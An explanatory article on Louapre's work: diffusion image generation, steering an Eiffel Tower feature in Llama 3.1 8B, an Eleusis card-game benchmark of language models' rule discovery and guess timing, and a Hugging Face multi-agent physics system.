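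Another of those posts introduces a video about his own research on learning, though not in machines. In a 2022 paper, he and Stuart Bartlett simulated spots of reacting chemicals that can maintain and copy themselves. The system is very simple and has no neurons, real or artificial, but when they added substances that serve as short-term and long-term memory, the spots could learn from experience whether two other chemicals around them tended to appear together.

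In the video on image generators, Louapre returned to the application he had liked best in 2016 and explained some of the principles of diffusion, the technique behind DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Training starts with a real picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x = \sqrt{s}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-s}\,\varepsilon$$

The picture is untouched when $s$ is 1 and replaced entirely by noise when $s$ is 0. The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it. Since the programmers know what noise they added, they can measure the error and reduce it as before. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats this many times. The network can also take a written description as input, which steers each step towards, for example, a bedroom with a red carpet.

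Many generators save computation by doing all this on a compressed version of the picture. In an example from teaching slides by LIRIS (2025), a computing laboratory in Lyon, compression reduces a colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. According to the slides, diffusion has replaced most other approaches, including the GANs that generated the bedroom pictures of 2016.

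## Experiments on language models at Hugging Face

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers. Its platform for sharing AI models and data now has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to the chip maker NVIDIA, which agreed in August 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In early December, NVIDIA still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

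Louapre was still at Ubisoft in late September 2025, but by 18 November he had published an article with Hugging Face as his affiliation, so he probably joined that autumn. His Hugging Face profile gives no job title but lists his interests as large language models, mechanistic interpretability, machine learning and games, and education.

### A language model obsessed with the Eiffel Tower

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network's internal calculations produce its answers. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. To find patterns spread across many of these numbers, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a pattern called a feature, and some features match recognisable concepts.

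If a feature represents a concept, strengthening it should change what the model writes. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and put the resulting model, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours. The model kept bringing up the bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), Louapre tried to do the same with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its learned settings and modify how it runs. He chose the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris.

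He picked a feature in layer 15 of 32 and changed the activations $x$ in that layer to

$$x + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction (with length 1) and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Below a strength of 5, almost nothing happened. Well above 10, the model wrote "E E E E E". The best value was 8.5, about half the typical size of $x$ in that layer.

Even then the results were mediocre. Another language model graded 400 answers on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages were 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score was only 0.44, because an answer that failed completely on one criterion got zero overall. An unmodified Llama instructed to mention the tower in every answer scored 1.67.

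Holding the feature at a fixed level, instead of adding to its existing value, made the model mention the tower more often without making the text worse. Penalising repeated words also helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was hardly better than steering one. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* suggests that the features duplicate one another or that the search missed the best combination of strengths, but does not settle which. These results cover one concept in one small model. Instructing a chatbot to talk about the Eiffel Tower clearly works better than steering it, but steering also tests whether a feature affects what the model writes, and it showed that this feature does.

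### Eleusis, a card game about discovery

Louapre's next study examined models' behaviour rather than their internal workings. It used the card game Eleusis, which Robert Abbott designed in the 1950s as a simulation of scientific discovery. One player invents a secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", which represents a law of nature. The others experiment by playing cards and learn only whether each card is allowed.

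Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, turned this into a test for a single player. He wrote 26 rules and dealt each one three times, so every model played 78 rounds, with the same deals as the others. The model holds 12 cards and has up to 30 turns to find the rule. On each turn it must give:

- a short summary of its reasoning
- the card it plays
- its best current idea of the rule
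- its confidence in that idea, from 0 to 10, where 7 means a 70% chance of being right
- whether it wants to guess officially

Only official guesses count, and the score for a round is

$$\text{score} = (31 - \text{turns}) - 2 \times \text{wrong guesses}.$$

A model that finds the rule on turn 12 after two wrong guesses gets $19 - 4 = 15$ points. The round ends early if the score falls to zero. A model can get the full 30 points only by luck, since finding a rule takes some experiments.

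Checking a guess is difficult because the same rule can be worded in different ways, such as "alternating colours" and "red follows black, black follows red". Louapre therefore has another language model translate the guess into computer code. His program then simulates 100 ways the game could continue, each up to 40 turns long. On every turn, it tests whether the guess and the real rule allow the same cards out of all 52, and it marks the guess wrong if they differ even once.

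The simulations start from the current state of the game, which is fairer than starting a new one. If the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, every later card must also be red, so the program accepts "only red cards" as a valid answer.

### The scores

The abstract mentions 12 models, but the page now lists 15. The 9 February version had 12 entries, including two for Gemini 3 Flash with different amounts of reasoning. Louapre later added Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without updating the abstract.

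Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 17.3 points per round, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0 and the open-weight model Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT OSS 20B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest averages, between 11 and 12. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones, but Louapre had not added any by July 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The 0.3-point gap between first and second is too small to mean much. If single-round scores typically differ from the average by about 8 points, an average over 78 rounds is uncertain by about $8/\sqrt{78} \approx 0.9$ points. Giving everyone the same deals reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but hardly enough to make the lead convincing.

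In the February version, the models found the rule "only red cards" every time, but they found the hardest rule, in which ranks must come in pairs, in only 8% of rounds. Difficulty depended on familiarity as well as logic, since "only face cards" was easier than "only aces, twos and threes", though the code for the two rules is equally complex.

### When is a guess worth the risk?

A player with a promising idea can guess now or play another card to test it. Suppose the idea has a probability $p$ of being right, and that one more turn would settle the matter. Guessing now saves one point if the idea is right and costs two if it is wrong, so on average it pays when

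$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At 80% confidence, guessing gains 0.4 points on average. At 50% it loses half a point.

Louapre uses two-thirds as the ideal threshold throughout, but the ideal depends on how quickly new evidence arrives. If a player would need $k$ more turns to be sure of the rule, a right guess now saves $k$ points, and the threshold is $2/(k+2)$, or one-third for four turns. With rules such as "only aces", a player may need many cards to be sure, so one with well-founded confidence should guess much earlier.

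GPT 5.2 Pro shows how expensive caution can be. It eventually solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but came only fifth. It made 0.13 wrong guesses per round, which cost it about 0.3 points. But once it had the right rule, it waited 4.6 turns on average before guessing, which cost 4.6 points. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Points lost to wrong guesses | Points lost to delay | Total |
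|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT 5.2 (high reasoning) | 0.28 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low reasoning) | about 1 | about 2 | about 2 | about 4 |

Louapre describes three "scientist personalities": cautious, bold and balanced. The GPT 5.2 models are cautious, while Gemini 3 Flash is balanced because its two kinds of loss are about equal. Louapre regards balance as the best strategy, but the score depends on the total loss, and two equal losses can both be large. Gemini 3 Flash scored hardly better than GPT 5.2.

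Some of the delay is reasonable. A player who has the right rule in mind after four cards may have good reason to give it only a 40% chance and keep playing. The calculation still counts those turns as lost because it uses the real rule, which the player can't see.

### Overconfidence and complicated rules

According to Louapre, all the models were overconfident to some degree, though GPT 5.2 Pro's stated confidence nearly matched its actual success rate. When models reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. At that success rate, a guess that appears to gain 0.4 points on average actually loses 1.4.

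Most models avoided some of the damage by seldom guessing when their stated confidence was below 80%. Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning guessed only a third of the time even at 90%. A well-calibrated player should guess far more often at that level, but holding back made sense for this model because its answers were correct much less often than its stated confidence implied.

The 20% figure depends on a strict check, which counts "ranks 5 to 10" as wrong if the rule is "ranks 5 to 9". The figure also counts turns rather than separate ideas. A stuck model may report 80% confidence in wrong rules for ten turns in a row, whereas a correct rule tends to end the round soon, so a few difficult rounds can lower the success rate a lot. This is still overconfidence, because a good player who has been stuck for ten turns should become less sure.

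Louapre also found that models proposed needlessly complicated rules, although he had told them that the rules were usually simple. In one round, Claude Haiku 4.5 had seen the game accept

$$6♠,\ 6♦,\ 9♠,\ 9♦,\ 7♠,\ 7♦,\ 9♠.$$

The rule was that ranks come in pairs. Haiku's proposed rule included this, but also required spades and diamonds to alternate and allowed each rank to appear only twice. The third 9 already on the table contradicts this proposal, which Louapre presents as the right rule with unnecessary additions. Haiku also ruled out another 9 as the next card, although 9 was the only rank allowed.

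To measure how much the models overcomplicated their rules, Louapre compared the complexity of the code for each proposed rule with that of the real one. The median proposal was 32% more complex for GPT OSS 120B, 15% for GPT OSS 20B and 5% for Haiku. For most of the other models, it was about as complex as the real rule. The models did sometimes propose overcomplicated rules, but the measurements don't show a general tendency to do so.

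### Does timing matter as much as finding the rule?

Louapre's main conclusion is that these personalities determine success "almost as much" as the ability to find the answer. The best evidence is a comparison between GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2. GPT 5.2 with high reasoning solved 95% of its rounds, while Kimi solved about 77%, estimated from its results on rules of different difficulty. Yet Kimi scored higher, 16.2 to 15.1. Louapre cites Kimi's score as a sign that open-weight models can compete in scientific reasoning. Kimi can compete, but it beat GPT 5.2 by committing sooner, not by finding more rules.

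For a more general test, Louapre recalculated the scores as if guessing carried no penalty and every model guessed on every turn. The difference from the real score is what a model lost through poor timing. In the February version, this loss ranged from under 3 points to over 4. The recalculated scores varied more, from about 16 for Haiku to 20.5 for Opus 4.5, and the ranking hardly changed. For those 12 entries, finding the rule quickly mattered more than deciding when to guess.

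GPT 5.2 Pro, which Louapre added later, is the best evidence that timing can matter as much as he says, but it is also the most extreme example. It would have gained more than 6 points and overtaken Opus 4.5.

The study has other limits, most of which Louapre points out himself. He used only one set of instructions, so the personalities may partly be reactions to his wording. Telling the models to guess when their confidence is above 67% might change them considerably. "Personality" is also a rather strong word for something that changes so easily with the settings. At 90% confidence, Gemini 3 Flash guessed more than 60% of the time with more reasoning and a third of the time with less.

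No humans played, so it is impossible to say whether 17 points is good. The models might look better or worse compared with people, who are often overconfident too.

Louapre didn't analyse how the models chose their experiments, which is the most important gap for a test of scientific ability. Someone who suspects "only hearts" and keeps playing hearts will see every card accepted, even if the real rule is "only red cards". Playing a diamond would reveal the mistake. A model may do badly because it reasons poorly from the evidence or because it collects poor evidence, and the scores don't show which. The data include the cards the models chose, so someone could still check this without running the games again.

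### A team of agents for theoretical physics

In May 2026, Louapre returned to theoretical physics when he announced "our agentic framework". Wolf (2026), a co-founder of Hugging Face, shared the announcement the next day. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) describes a system that splits a physics problem among nine roles, including a planner, a researcher, a "computer" that writes and runs code, and a reviewer that looks for mistakes. The system is a team project, and it is unclear how much of it is Louapre's work.

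The system addresses the tendency of a model working alone to settle on an early idea and not question it, a weakness similar to the one in the card game. One test problem concerns quantum computers, whose basic units, qubits, are prone to errors. Four physical qubits store the information of two, which makes it possible to detect some errors and discard the affected results. The task is to calculate the probability that a result that passes the check is correct, for a given amount of noise. This requires sorting through about a million combinations of errors.

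Gemini 3 Flash got this right in 2 of 40 attempts. Its most common answer was that the result was certain to be correct however noisy the machine, which makes no sense. Another of its formulas gave a probability of 25 with no noise, although a probability can't exceed 1. With the nine roles, the same model solved the problem in all 20 attempts. The reviewer could catch such answers by checking simple cases, as a physicist would.

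On CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, the system raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 17.7% to 31.4%. This was the highest score at the time, but GPT 5.5 Pro had reached 30.6% without the system, a difference of about half a problem. The improvement over Gemini alone is much larger, though some of it may come from the extra computation rather than the division of labour. Giving a single model the same amount of computation would help to separate the two effects.

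Newer models have since passed that score without such a system. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7% on the original problems.
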